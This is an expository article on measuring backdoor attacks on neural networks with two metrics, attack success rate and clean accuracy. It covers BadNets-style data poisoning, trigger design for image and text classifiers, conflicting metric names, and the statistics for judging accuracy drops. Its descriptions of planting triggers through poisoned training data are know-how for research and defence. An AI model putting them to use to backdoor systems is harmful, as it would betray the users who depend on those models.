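# Attack Success Rate and Clean Accuracy in Measuring Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks

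## What a backdoor attack is and why it takes two numbers to measure

A backdoor attack makes a neural network give an output the attacker chose in advance whenever an input carries a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network behaves as its user expects. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is malicious code that lets an intruder into a system, for example by accepting a password that only the intruder knows. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) illustrated the parallel with a face-recognition door lock that an insider has tampered with, so that anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses passes for an employee with access to most rooms.

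Researchers measure such an attack with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the backdoored network labels correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs for which the network gives the attacker's chosen output. Researchers differ on whether to count inputs whose correct label is already that output.

### A poisoned road sign

Backdoor attacks are usually studied on classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, a large collection of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on a training set, which pairs inputs with their correct labels, come close to those labels. The network may do well on these inputs only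 because it has memorised them, so the user keeps a separate test set of labelled inputs not used in training and counts how many the network gets right.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. In one version, the attacker takes photographs of stop signs from the training set, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labels the results "speed limit". These are poisoned training examples, and the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added is the poison rate. The training set still holds plenty of ordinary, correctly labelled stop signs, so the network learns to recognise stop signs but to classify those with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and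 a test photograph with the square pasted on is a triggered input. The attack also worked with a physical trigger. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign.

Gu and colleagues explain how one network can hold both behaviours without one spoiling the other by imagining two networks side by side. One reads the sign, the other looks only for the trigger, and a last layer outputs the attacker's label whenever the second network detects the trigger. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture (the number and size of the layers), so poisoned training has to fit both jobs into the weights of a single network.

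Poisoning the data is only one way to plant a backdoor. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeBackdoor* that an attacker with enough access can also change the training algorithm or tune the weights directly. The two numbers apply in every case, since an evaluator needs only the model's inputs and outputs to compute them.

### The attacker's two goals

Both numbers follow from what the attacker wants, which *BadNets* states for the case of outsourced training. A user who lacks the hardware to train a network sends a description of it to an outside trainer and gets the weights back. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she measures the network's accuracy on held-out data (Gu and colleagues call it a validation set) and accepts the network only if the accuracy reaches some figure $a^*$. That figure might come from her knowledge of the task, from a simpler model that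 she trained herself, or from her contract with the trainer. A malicious trainer has to pass the check:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

Here $F_{\Theta^{adv}}$ is the network with the attacker's weights, $D_{valid}$ is the user's held-out data and $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy. The attacker has no access to $D_{valid}$ and cannot tune the network to those particular images, so the network has to be good at the task in general.

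The attacker also wants the trigger to work. For every input $x$ that carries it, Gu and colleagues require

$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the label that the attacker has picked for that input and $\Theta^*$ are the weights that honest training would have produced. In words, the backdoored network gives the attacker's label, and an honest network would have given another.

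To measure clean accuracy, the evaluator repeats the user's check on a test set of the same kind. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works. It relaxes the requirement that the attack work on every triggered input, which a real network hardly ever meets. The share an attacker needs is a matter of convention. Chen and colleagues give above 90% as their example of a high rate, and Popovic and colleagues write that most attacks require more than 95%. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) observes that aiming for a high ASR has also influenced how researchers design and test defences.

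Gu and colleagues' formula compares the backdoored network with an honest one on the same triggered input, but ASR as most papers define it involves no honest network. If an honest network would already have mistaken some triggered dog for a cat, and "cat" is the target class, ASR counts the same mistake by the backdoored network as a successful attack, while the formula does not. An evaluator can restore the comparison by training a reference clean model in the same way but without the poisoned data, and measuring it too. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does this for both metrics, with the same triggered test inputs for the two models.

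The condition on triggers in *BadNets* also covers untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. These attacks have no target output to count, so Gu and colleagues report accuracy on triggered images instead.

### Why neither number is enough alone

Attack success rate (ASR) alone is not enough to judge a backdoor attack, because a useless classifier can score 100%. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. Suppose a program ignores its input and always answers "cat". If "cat" is the target class, the program classifies every triggered image as the attacker wants, so its ASR is 100%. On the ordinary test set it gets only the 1,000 cats right, so its clean accuracy is 10%, and any user who checks its accuracy will reject it. With more classes its clean accuracy is even lower (1% on 100 balanced classes,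 0.5% on 200), but its ASR stays at 100%.

Real attacks have had a milder form of the same fault. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work on collaborative training in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues expected this attack to fail in practice because a validation set would reveal the model's poor performance.

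Clean accuracy alone fails in the opposite way, because a network can score well on it without having a backdoor. In *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a common image network (PreAct-ResNet18) on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and it classified 93.65% of the test images correctly. Its ASR is close to zero, though ordinary errors will put some triggered images in the target class. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels and the trigger did not affect them, about 0.7% of the images from the other classes would be classified as any given target (6.35% divided by nine). But errors are not spread evenly. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured the rate for two pairs of classes on models trained with clean labels, and found that 0.1% of triggered trucks were classified as deer but 6.1% of triggered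 dogs were classified as cats.

Clean accuracy alone cannot distinguish this cleanly trained network from a successfully backdoored one, or a working backdoor from a broken one. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) illustrates the second problem. It tests what happens to an attack when someone compresses the poisoned images, much as a JPEG file does, before the victim trains on them. On CIFAR-10, the reference clean model had a clean accuracy of 93.57%. A model poisoned with FTrojan, an existing attack that spreads its trigger thinly over the fine detail of the image, had 92.21%, and one poisoned with the paper's own attack, which was built to survive compression, had 93.28%. The two poisoned models had similar clean accuracy, but the ASR was 12.53% for FTrojan and 100% for the new attack. Compression had largely wiped out the FTrojan trigger, so the network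 learned almost nothing about it from the poisoned data.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy have to be reported separately. If they were averaged, the program that always answers "cat" would score 55, the FTrojan model about 52 and the network that was not attacked about 47. A useless classifier would score higher than both a failed attack and no attack at all, and nobody could tell from the averages which was which.

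Papers often describe ASR as a backdoor's strength and clean accuracy as its stealth. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) does so, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) says that an effective attack keeps clean accuracy high to stay stealthy. This description is fair if the user checks only accuracy, but a user who can inspect the training data has other ways to find the attack. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on the frequency content of images, and it distinguished their attack's images from benign ones with a balanced accuracy of 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The same trigger pattern lowered the model's clean accuracy by only 0.29 points.

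### Which inputs go to which class

The road-sign attack makes the network assign one wrong label to one kind of sign, but an attacker can have other goals, and the goal determines which triggered inputs count as successes.

- In an all-to-one attack, triggered inputs of every class go to one target class.
- In an all-to-all attack, triggered inputs of each class go to a different class, usually the next one in order, so that a triggered 3 becomes a 4.
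- In a source-specific attack, the trigger is meant to work only on inputs from chosen classes, such as stop signs.
- In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training inputs but leaves their correct labels in place, so that someone who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

"Clean-label" describes the training data, while the other three terms describe what happens at test time, so an attack can be both clean-label and all-to-one. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls the opposite of clean-label "dirty-label". Wu and colleagues call the two types "label consistent" and "label inconsistent".

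Older and newer papers sometimes use similar terms for different things. The "single target attack" in *BadNets* makes the network classify triggered images of one digit as one other digit, so it is source-specific, not all-to-one. Popovic and colleagues use "sample-agnostic" as another name for all-to-one attacks, while in *BackdoorBench* and *LoRA as Oracle* it describes a trigger that looks the same on every image.

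### The names of the two numbers

Chen and colleagues reported the two numbers in 2017 as "attack success rate" and "standard test accuracy". They counted a prediction as matching a label only if the network gave that label a probability above 0.85, since a face-recognition lock would reject a less certain match. The name "attack success rate" is still used, but "standard test accuracy" has been replaced by half a dozen abbreviations for the same quantity.

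The abbreviation "BA" can refer to either number. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared network without pooling their data, papers often use the terms "main task accuracy" (MA) and "backdoor accuracy" (BA). *CrowdGuard* (2022) defines BA as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label, which is the ASR. Elsewhere, BA commonly stands for "benign accuracy", which is the clean accuracy.

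| Abbreviation | Written out | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | clean accuracy | clean accuracy | *On the Privacy of LLMs* |
| CACC | clean accuracy | clean accuracy | *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* |
| C-Acc | clean accuracy | clean accuracy | Wu and colleagues |
| CDA | clean data accuracy | clean accuracy | *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* |
| CTA | clean test accuracy | clean accuracy | *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* |
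| BA | benign accuracy | clean accuracy | Li and colleagues |
| BA | backdoor accuracy | attack success rate | *CrowdGuard* |
| ASR | attack success rate | attack success rate | Wu and colleagues |
| PTA | poison test accuracy | attack success rate | *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* |

The two meanings of BA are easy to confuse because a good attack makes both numbers high. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a BA of 95.71% on CIFAR-10, which is an attack success rate. Li and colleagues report a BA of 93.28% on the same images, but theirs is the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

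The term "clean accuracy" can mislead even when spelled out. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the clean model's accuracy and calls the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images "test accuracy" (TA). For one attack on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a test accuracy of 70.49%, 2.69 points higher than the clean accuracy, which must therefore be 67.80%. A reader who took "clean accuracy" in its usual sense would attribute the 67.80% to the backdoored model and conclude that the attack had lowered accuracy by 2.69 points, when the backdoored model was actually more accurate by that amount.

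## Measuring clean accuracy and deciding whether it has dropped

To decide whether a backdoor has reduced clean accuracy, an evaluator needs to know how accurate a model trained without the backdoor would be on the same task and how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### The two formulas

Take $N$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ without triggers, and their correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The clean accuracy of a model $f$ is

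$$\mathrm{CA}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's label for $x_i$, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The clean accuracy drop compares the backdoored model $f_{bd}$ with the reference clean model $f_{ref}$:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{CA}(f_{ref}) - \mathrm{CA}(f_{bd})$$

A positive drop means that the backdoored model has lower clean accuracy than the clean model. Drops are measured in percentage points, so a fall from 90.0% to 87.1% is a drop of 2.9 points (a relative loss of 3.2%). Some papers subtract the other way round. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) defines "ACC Drop" as the backdoored model's accuracy minus the clean model's, so a higher value means less damage.

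In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Only about 48% of the AI conference papers and 39% of the security conference papers reported clean accuracy, while about 65% and 80%, respectively, reported attack success rate.

### Training the reference clean model

The reference clean model represents what the user would have received from an honest trainer. To build it, the evaluator trains the same architecture on the training set as it was before the attack, with the same learning rate, image augmentation and number of passes through the data. This means restoring the originals of any images the attacker altered and removing any images the attacker added, such as the stamped copies of handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues included alongside the originals.

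Both models then label the same test images, which nobody has used to train either model or tune the attack. If an attacker tries ten trigger settings and keeps the one with the best test accuracy, that accuracy will be partly due to luck. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, avoided this by setting aside a fifth of the training data for choosing models and attack settings, and using the test set only for the final measurement.

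"The same training" is sometimes ambiguous. In some of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training on the poisoned data to converge. Training the reference with the original settings shows how much accuracy the user lost by hiring this trainer, while using the attacker's settings isolates the effect of the poisoned data. Either choice is defensible if the write-up states which one was used.

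A clean accuracy taken from another paper can be a misleading reference, even if that paper used the same network and dataset. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) reports figures that illustrate this for semi-supervised learning, in which a network learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. With one architecture and 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images, its unpoisoned models scored 89.5% when trained with a method called UDA and 94.3% with another called FlexMatch. Its attack on a third method, FixMatch, produced a backdoored model with 93.5% clean accuracy. This is 0.8 points below the FlexMatch figure, but 2.4 points above the 91.1% of the unpoisoned FixMatch model, which is the correct reference.

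Even a clean baseline from the same paper can be the wrong comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained for 200,000 iterations in their main experiments but cut FixMatch to 50,000 in some side experiments to save time. Anyone who compared a short backdoored run with a long clean one would mistake the effect of less training for the effect of the backdoor.

### When the drop is negative

A backdoored model can score higher than its reference. Gu and colleagues trained a network with an all-to-all backdoor on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the reference, so the drop in clean accuracy was −0.02 percentage points. (They report the gap as 0.03, which is what the per-class errors give before rounding.) The gap amounts to two or three of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The test found no loss of accuracy, but a difference this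 small isn't evidence that a backdoor improves digit recognition.

The 2.4-point gain for FixMatch is harder to dismiss. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the trigger, which they add only to images of the target class, gives the network an extra signal for learning that class. But accuracy on the target class rose only from 97.5% to 97.6%. With ten equal classes, even a rise to 100% would have added only 0.25 points to the average. Nearly all of the gain must have come from the other nine classes or from differences between training runs.

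### What the average hides

Clean accuracy is an average over test images, so a backdoor can reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average. This is easy to see in the road-sign network that Gu and colleagues attacked, which has only three classes. They used the yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower as triggers, always with "speed limit" as the target class. The table gives accuracy on clean signs, in percent.

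| Class | Reference clean model | Yellow-square backdoor | Bomb backdoor | Flower backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy of all three backdoored networks as comparable to the reference. With the bomb trigger, average clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12. The averages are consistent with a test set in which a little under a quarter of the signs are speed-limit signs, so the 12-point loss would account for about 2.7 points of the overall drop. With the flower trigger, average clean accuracy rose because the network got better at warning signs, but accuracy on speed-limit signs still fell by 3.6 points.

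Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, work out the arithmetic behind this. They compare a backdoored model before and after a defence has altered it, but the formula holds for any two models. If $n_c$ of the $N$ test images belong to class $c$, and $\Delta_c$ is the drop in accuracy on that class, then

$$\Delta = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N}\,\Delta_c$$

With $C$ classes of equal size, a loss of $\delta$ points in one class lowers the average by only $\delta/C$. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by a quarter of a point. Gains in other classes can cancel that drop. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, while the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

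Accuracy on the target class is worth reporting separately, because poisoning changes what the network learns about that class most directly. A dirty-label attack puts images of other classes under the target label, and a clean-label attack gives the network an easy pattern to rely on instead of the class's real features. Shejwalkar and colleagues report "target class accuracy", the accuracy on trigger-free test images of the target class, alongside clean accuracy and ASR. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, their FixMatch model's clean accuracy stayed at 94.5% after the attack, while its target class accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.9%. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also reports both accuracies. Its attack on a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 93% to 91% overall and from 94% to 93%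 on the target class, so most of the loss was in the other classes.

Target-class accuracy does not replace the full table of per-class accuracies. Song and colleagues found one defence that lowered target-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 52 points while overall accuracy fell by 1.91. But in 36 of their 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence, the target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition. With ten classes, or even 43, an evaluator can report the accuracy of each. For tasks with more classes, Song and colleagues suggest reporting the largest loss in any class and the average loss over the worst-hit fifth of the classes. An evaluator can also compute both against the reference clean model.

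### Whether the test set can show a difference

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error measures how far the result typically strays for this reason. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ images it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For an accuracy of 94% measured on 10,000 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06 / 10{,}000} = 0.0024$, or 0.24 percentage points. The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy in 95% of cases, so a measurement of 94% suggests a true accuracy of roughly 93.5% to 94.5%.

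Suppose the reference clean model scores 94.0% and the backdoored one 93.7%. If each had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.34 points, too large to distinguish a 0.3-point drop from noise. But both models label the same images, and most images are easy enough for both to get right or hard enough for both to get wrong. Only the images that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy, so counting those gives a more sensitive test.

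Let $b$ be the number of images that only the reference gets right and $c$ the number that only the backdoored model gets right. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

With $b = 150$ and $c = 120$, the drop is $30/10{,}000$, or 0.3 points, and the standard error is $\sqrt{269.9}/10{,}000$, or 0.16 points. The drop is now 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.62 points, which is suggestive but just short of the usual standard of evidence. The corresponding test is McNemar's test. The evaluator has to save each model's prediction for every image, because the two accuracies alone don't determine $b$ and $c$.

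A stricter standard of stealth requires the backdoored network to give the same answer as the clean one on every benign input. Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, attack networks that classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, and write this goal as $f_b(G) = f_c(G)$ for every benign graph $G$. Two models can have equal accuracy and still disagree on individual inputs. By the same counts, the two models in the example differ by 0.3 points in accuracy but disagree on at least 270 images, or 2.7% of the test set. Two clean models trained separately would also disagree on some images, so this count should be compared with the disagreement between two clean runs.

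Accuracy measured on fewer images has a larger standard error. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the standard error of a 94% target-class accuracy is 0.75 points, and the one-point fall that Yu and colleagues measured on the target class corresponds to about ten images. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If one of two models is right and the other wrong on 20 images of each class, the standard error of each class's drop is about 4.5 points, and the worst of the 100 classes will show a loss of around 11 points by chance alone. The 52-point loss is far larger than chance would produce, but a worst-class loss of 9 or 10 points on CIFAR-100 may be due to chance.

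### Why one training run is not enough

The paired calculation applies to two particular trained models. If the evaluator trained them again, the results would change, because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. A program generates these random choices from a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a somewhat different network, even when the training data is clean. The attacker's random choice of which images to poison adds more variation.

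To measure this, the evaluator trains $K$ reference models and $K$ backdoored models, each with its own seed, and compares the two means. If $s_{ref}$ and $s_{bd}$ are the standard deviations of clean accuracy across the runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{ref}^2 + s_{bd}^2}{K}}$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 points. With a single run of each model, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 points, so a drop of 0.3 could easily come from the seeds. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.13. More seeds do not remove the uncertainty from the test images, since every run uses the same ones.

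Corallo and colleagues ran each experiment with five seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of both metrics. In one task, the network has to add a given number to a handwritten digit. Its mean clean accuracy was 98.4% (standard deviation 0.1 points) when poisoned with a small fixed patch, and 96.9% (standard deviation 1.5 points) when poisoned with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. With a single WaNet run, they could have measured almost no loss or a loss of three points. Even the mean of the five runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

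ASR can vary far more across runs than clean accuracy. When the task was multiplication and the attacker's target was the answer 13, the patch attack had a mean ASR of 59.9% over five runs, with a deviation of 48.9 points. These figures are only possible if the backdoor took hold almost completely in about three runs and failed in the other two, so the mean describes none of the five models. Clean accuracy did not reflect this split, staying at 98.3% with a deviation of 0.3 points.

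Training with more seeds takes more computing time, which explains some thin reporting. Shejwalkar and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to train an ordinary supervised model on CIFAR-10, 28 hours for FixMatch, and six days for FixMatch on CIFAR-100. They give medians of five runs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, medians of three for STL-10 (another image set), and a single run for CIFAR-100. Even a median of several runs doesn't let the reader judge a small drop without a measure of spread. Yu and colleagues average three runs and round to whole percentages. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 91% when they poisoned 1% of the training images, but 93%, the same as the reference, at both 0.6% and 2%. Doubling the poison should not have removed a drop that the poison caused, so chance probably accounts for much of the two-point difference.

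### How small a drop is negligible

Authors have used reassuring words for drops in clean accuracy of very different sizes. The last column of the table shows how many more mistakes the backdoored model makes than its reference.

| Work and task | Reference | Backdoored | Drop (points) | Description | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, road signs, random wrong label | 90.0% | 86.4% | 3.6 | "only marginally lower" | 36% |
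| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 91% | 2 | "negligible impact" | 29% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, SVHN with FlexMatch | 85.4% | 83.9% | 1.5 | "negligible impact" | 10% |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), SVHN | 96.9% | 95.5% | 1.4 | "preserves clean performance" | 45% |

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes clean accuracy after its backdoor attacks as often "near baseline levels". The largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier on pictures of clothing. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a larger drop for the target class, where they call a fall of up to three points negligible.

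The smallest drop in the table comes with the largest proportional increase in mistakes, because the reference made so few. This is one reason to distrust any fixed limit in percentage points. A loss of 1.5 points adds a quarter to the errors of a model that is 94% accurate, but it would quadruple the errors of the MNIST network, which had an error rate of 0.5%. A small drop can also be too large to attribute to chance. If the SVHN figures in the last row come from the full test set of 26,032 images, the 1.4-point drop is more than eight standard errors from zero, even without pairing.

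Theory offers some reassurance but no threshold. Yu and colleagues prove a bound for clean-label attacks in which the attacker alters a share $\alpha$ of the target class's training images. With high probability, the network's error on new clean inputs is at most

$$\frac{4 - 2\alpha}{1 - \alpha} \times (\text{error on the poisoned training set}) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{train}}}\right)$$

where the last term shrinks as the number of training examples $N_{train}$ grows. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is 4.2, so a network with 1% error on its training data might have more than 4% on new inputs. The bound limits the error itself and not the gap to a clean model, and it is too loose to settle whether a two-point drop matters.

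A better limit comes from the accuracy the user requires, $a^*$ in the outsourcing scenario. If the reference has 94% and she requires 92%, she will accept a drop of up to two points, but if she requires 93.9%, she will reject a drop of 0.3 points. Without such a figure, the spread in accuracy between clean runs is a natural limit, because a drop within that spread would not stand out even to a user who trained a clean model herself. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows a much larger loss from defences, up to 5%, on the ground that more would leave the model unusable.

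The evaluator should fix the limit before measuring and compare it with the upper end of the interval, not with the measured drop. In the worked example, the drop was 0.3 points and the interval reached 0.62. The evaluator could therefore claim that this backdoored model stays within a one-point limit on clean inputs, but not that it stays within a half-point limit, even though 0.3 is less than 0.5.

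## Computing attack success rate when there is one target class

For an all-to-one attack, which has a single target class (written $t$ below), ASR is a simple proportion, and the main way to get it wrong is to count the wrong inputs in the denominator. With two classes, this mistake can make an attack that never works appear to succeed almost half the time.

### The calculation

1. Take a set of held-out test inputs with their correct labels, as for clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues, for example, split their face photographs into three separate sets, for training the network, making the poisoned examples and testing.
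2. Remove every input whose correct label is the target class. The inputs that remain are the eligible ones.
3. Apply the trigger to each eligible input.
4. Run the backdoored model on the triggered inputs and count how many it assigns to the target class.
5. Divide that count by the number of eligible inputs.

If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger applied and $E$ is the set of eligible inputs, the formula is

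$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[f(T(x_i)) = t], \qquad E = \{\,i : y_i \neq t\,\}$$

Suppose the target class is "cat" on CIFAR-10. Removing the 1,000 cats from the 10,000 test images leaves 9,000. If the model labels 8,500 of those as cats once they carry the trigger, the ASR is 8,500/9,000, or 94.4%. It is easy to divide the 8,500 by 10,000 by mistake, which gives 85.0% and limits even a perfect attack to 90%.

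The standard error has the same form as for clean accuracy, with the number of eligible inputs in place of the size of the test set. For 94.4% on 9,000 images it is 0.24 points. It can be much larger for text, where test sets are often small. The TREC question-classification dataset has only 500 test questions, so a 90% ASR would have a standard error of at least 1.3 points. When no triggered input is classified as the target class, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in $M$ attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/M$, which is 0.03% for 9,000 images and 0.6% for 500 questions.

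### Applying the trigger

The third step involves several decisions, including how strong to make the trigger. Chen and colleagues blend a pattern $k$ into an image $x$ by computing $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. An attacker wants a small $\alpha$ in the poisoned training images, so that nobody notices them, but can use a large one at test time. In one of their attacks, the glasses are faint in the training images ($\alpha = 0.2$) and solid in the test images ($\alpha = 1$). ASR rose with the test-time value in their experiments, so an ASR for a blended trigger is hard to interpret unless the write-up gives both values.

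The test should also apply the trigger before resizing and normalising the image, because a real attacker alters the image before the victim's software processes it. BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses this order. According to its documentation, *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset*, the code applies the trigger to the original image, converts the pixels to whole numbers and saves the result as a PNG file before the ordinary test preprocessing. The measured success rate therefore excludes any effect that depends on fractions of a pixel value, which the trigger would lose in a real image file.

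Some triggers do not fit every input. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) attacks text classifiers with a list of ordinary words that the attacker has made typical of the target class in the training data. To trigger a test sentence, the attacker goes through the list and inserts or substitutes each word wherever a language model finds a natural place for it. "I don't like this movie" becomes "just really don't like this film". The words "and" and "even" are also on the list, but the language model found no natural place for them in this sentence. Other sentences may accept fewer trigger words, or none. *BITE* defines ASR over all test instances that do not have the target label, including sentences that accept few or no trigger words. This is the right choice, because the attack has failed if such a sentence is not misclassified, and excluding these sentences would measure success only on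 those that suit the trigger.

Rewording can also change the correct answer. If the edits turned a negative review into a positive one, a model that answered "positive" would be right. Gupta and colleagues discard edits that move a sentence too far from its original meaning (a similarity score below 0.9), and they separately assess whether the poisoned sentences keep their labels. A yellow square on a stop sign doesn't change the correct label, but when a trigger rewrites the input, evaluators should read a sample of the results to check that the labels still apply.

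Chen and colleagues also describe an attack whose triggered inputs don't come from a test set. The trigger is a single photograph, such as the attacker's own face, and the triggered inputs are copies of it with random noise added to imitate the variation between cameras. Five poisoned examples among about 600,000 training images were enough to plant this backdoor. There are no target-class inputs to remove, and the denominator is the number of noisy copies the evaluator chooses to generate. An ASR of 100% for this attack means that the model reliably identifies one face as the target person, whereas for the glasses trigger it would mean that the model does so for anyone wearing the glasses.

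Finally, the evaluator has to decide which version of the model to test. The training code in *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack*, a BackdoorBench tutorial, measures the model on both the clean and the triggered test images after every pass through the training data. The version with the highest ASR may not be the one the victim would keep, because she cannot see the ASR. Gupta and colleagues imitate her choice by keeping the version with the best accuracy on a separate set of clean data.

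### What happens if target-class inputs stay in

When the target class is "cat", a triggered image of a cat that the model labels "cat" is no evidence of a backdoor, because the label is also correct. If the evaluator includes cat images when computing the attack success rate, these correct answers count as successes and can inflate the rate.

Let $N$ be the number of test inputs, $p$ the target class's share of them, and $r$ the share of triggered target-class inputs that the model still assigns to the target class. The $(1-p)N$ eligible inputs contribute $(1-p)N \times \mathrm{ASR}$ predictions of the target class, and the $pN$ target-class inputs contribute $pN \times r$. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives the rate that the evaluator will report:

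$$\mathrm{ASR}_{reported} = (1-p)\,\mathrm{ASR} + p\,r$$

Subtracting the true ASR leaves the error:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{reported} - \mathrm{ASR} = p\,(r - \mathrm{ASR})$$

The table shows the reported rate for test sets with classes of equal size, assuming the model still classifies 95% of triggered target-class inputs correctly ($r = 0.95$).

| Number of classes | True ASR 0% | True ASR 10% | True ASR 50% | True ASR 95% |
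|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 18.5% | 54.5% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 50.5% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 50.0% | 95.0% |

The error shrinks as the number of classes grows, and is negligible with a thousand classes. It also shrinks as the attack improves and the true ASR approaches $r$. If the true ASR is above $r$, the computed ASR is too low instead of too high. For example, a perfect attack on ten classes would have a computed ASR of 99.5%, because the model mislabels some of the triggered cats.

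The mistake can therefore go unnoticed in a paper about attacks but seriously distort the results of a paper about defences. Suppose an attack on CIFAR-10 has a true ASR of 98%. Leaving the cats in gives 97.7%, which is unlikely to raise suspicion. Now suppose one defence cuts the true ASR to 1% and another cuts it to 5%. The reported rates are 10.4% and 14.0%. The fivefold difference between the defences shrinks to a factor of about 1.3, and the better defence appears to let through one triggered image in ten instead of one in a hundred.

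A reader who knows that the target class stayed in can work backwards. Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, the true rate must satisfy

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{reported} - p}{1-p} \;\leq\; \mathrm{ASR} \;\leq\; \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{reported}}{1-p}$$

with 0 and 100% as the outer limits. The truth usually lies near the lower end, because a trigger that pushes inputs towards the target class rarely drives the target class's own inputs away from it.

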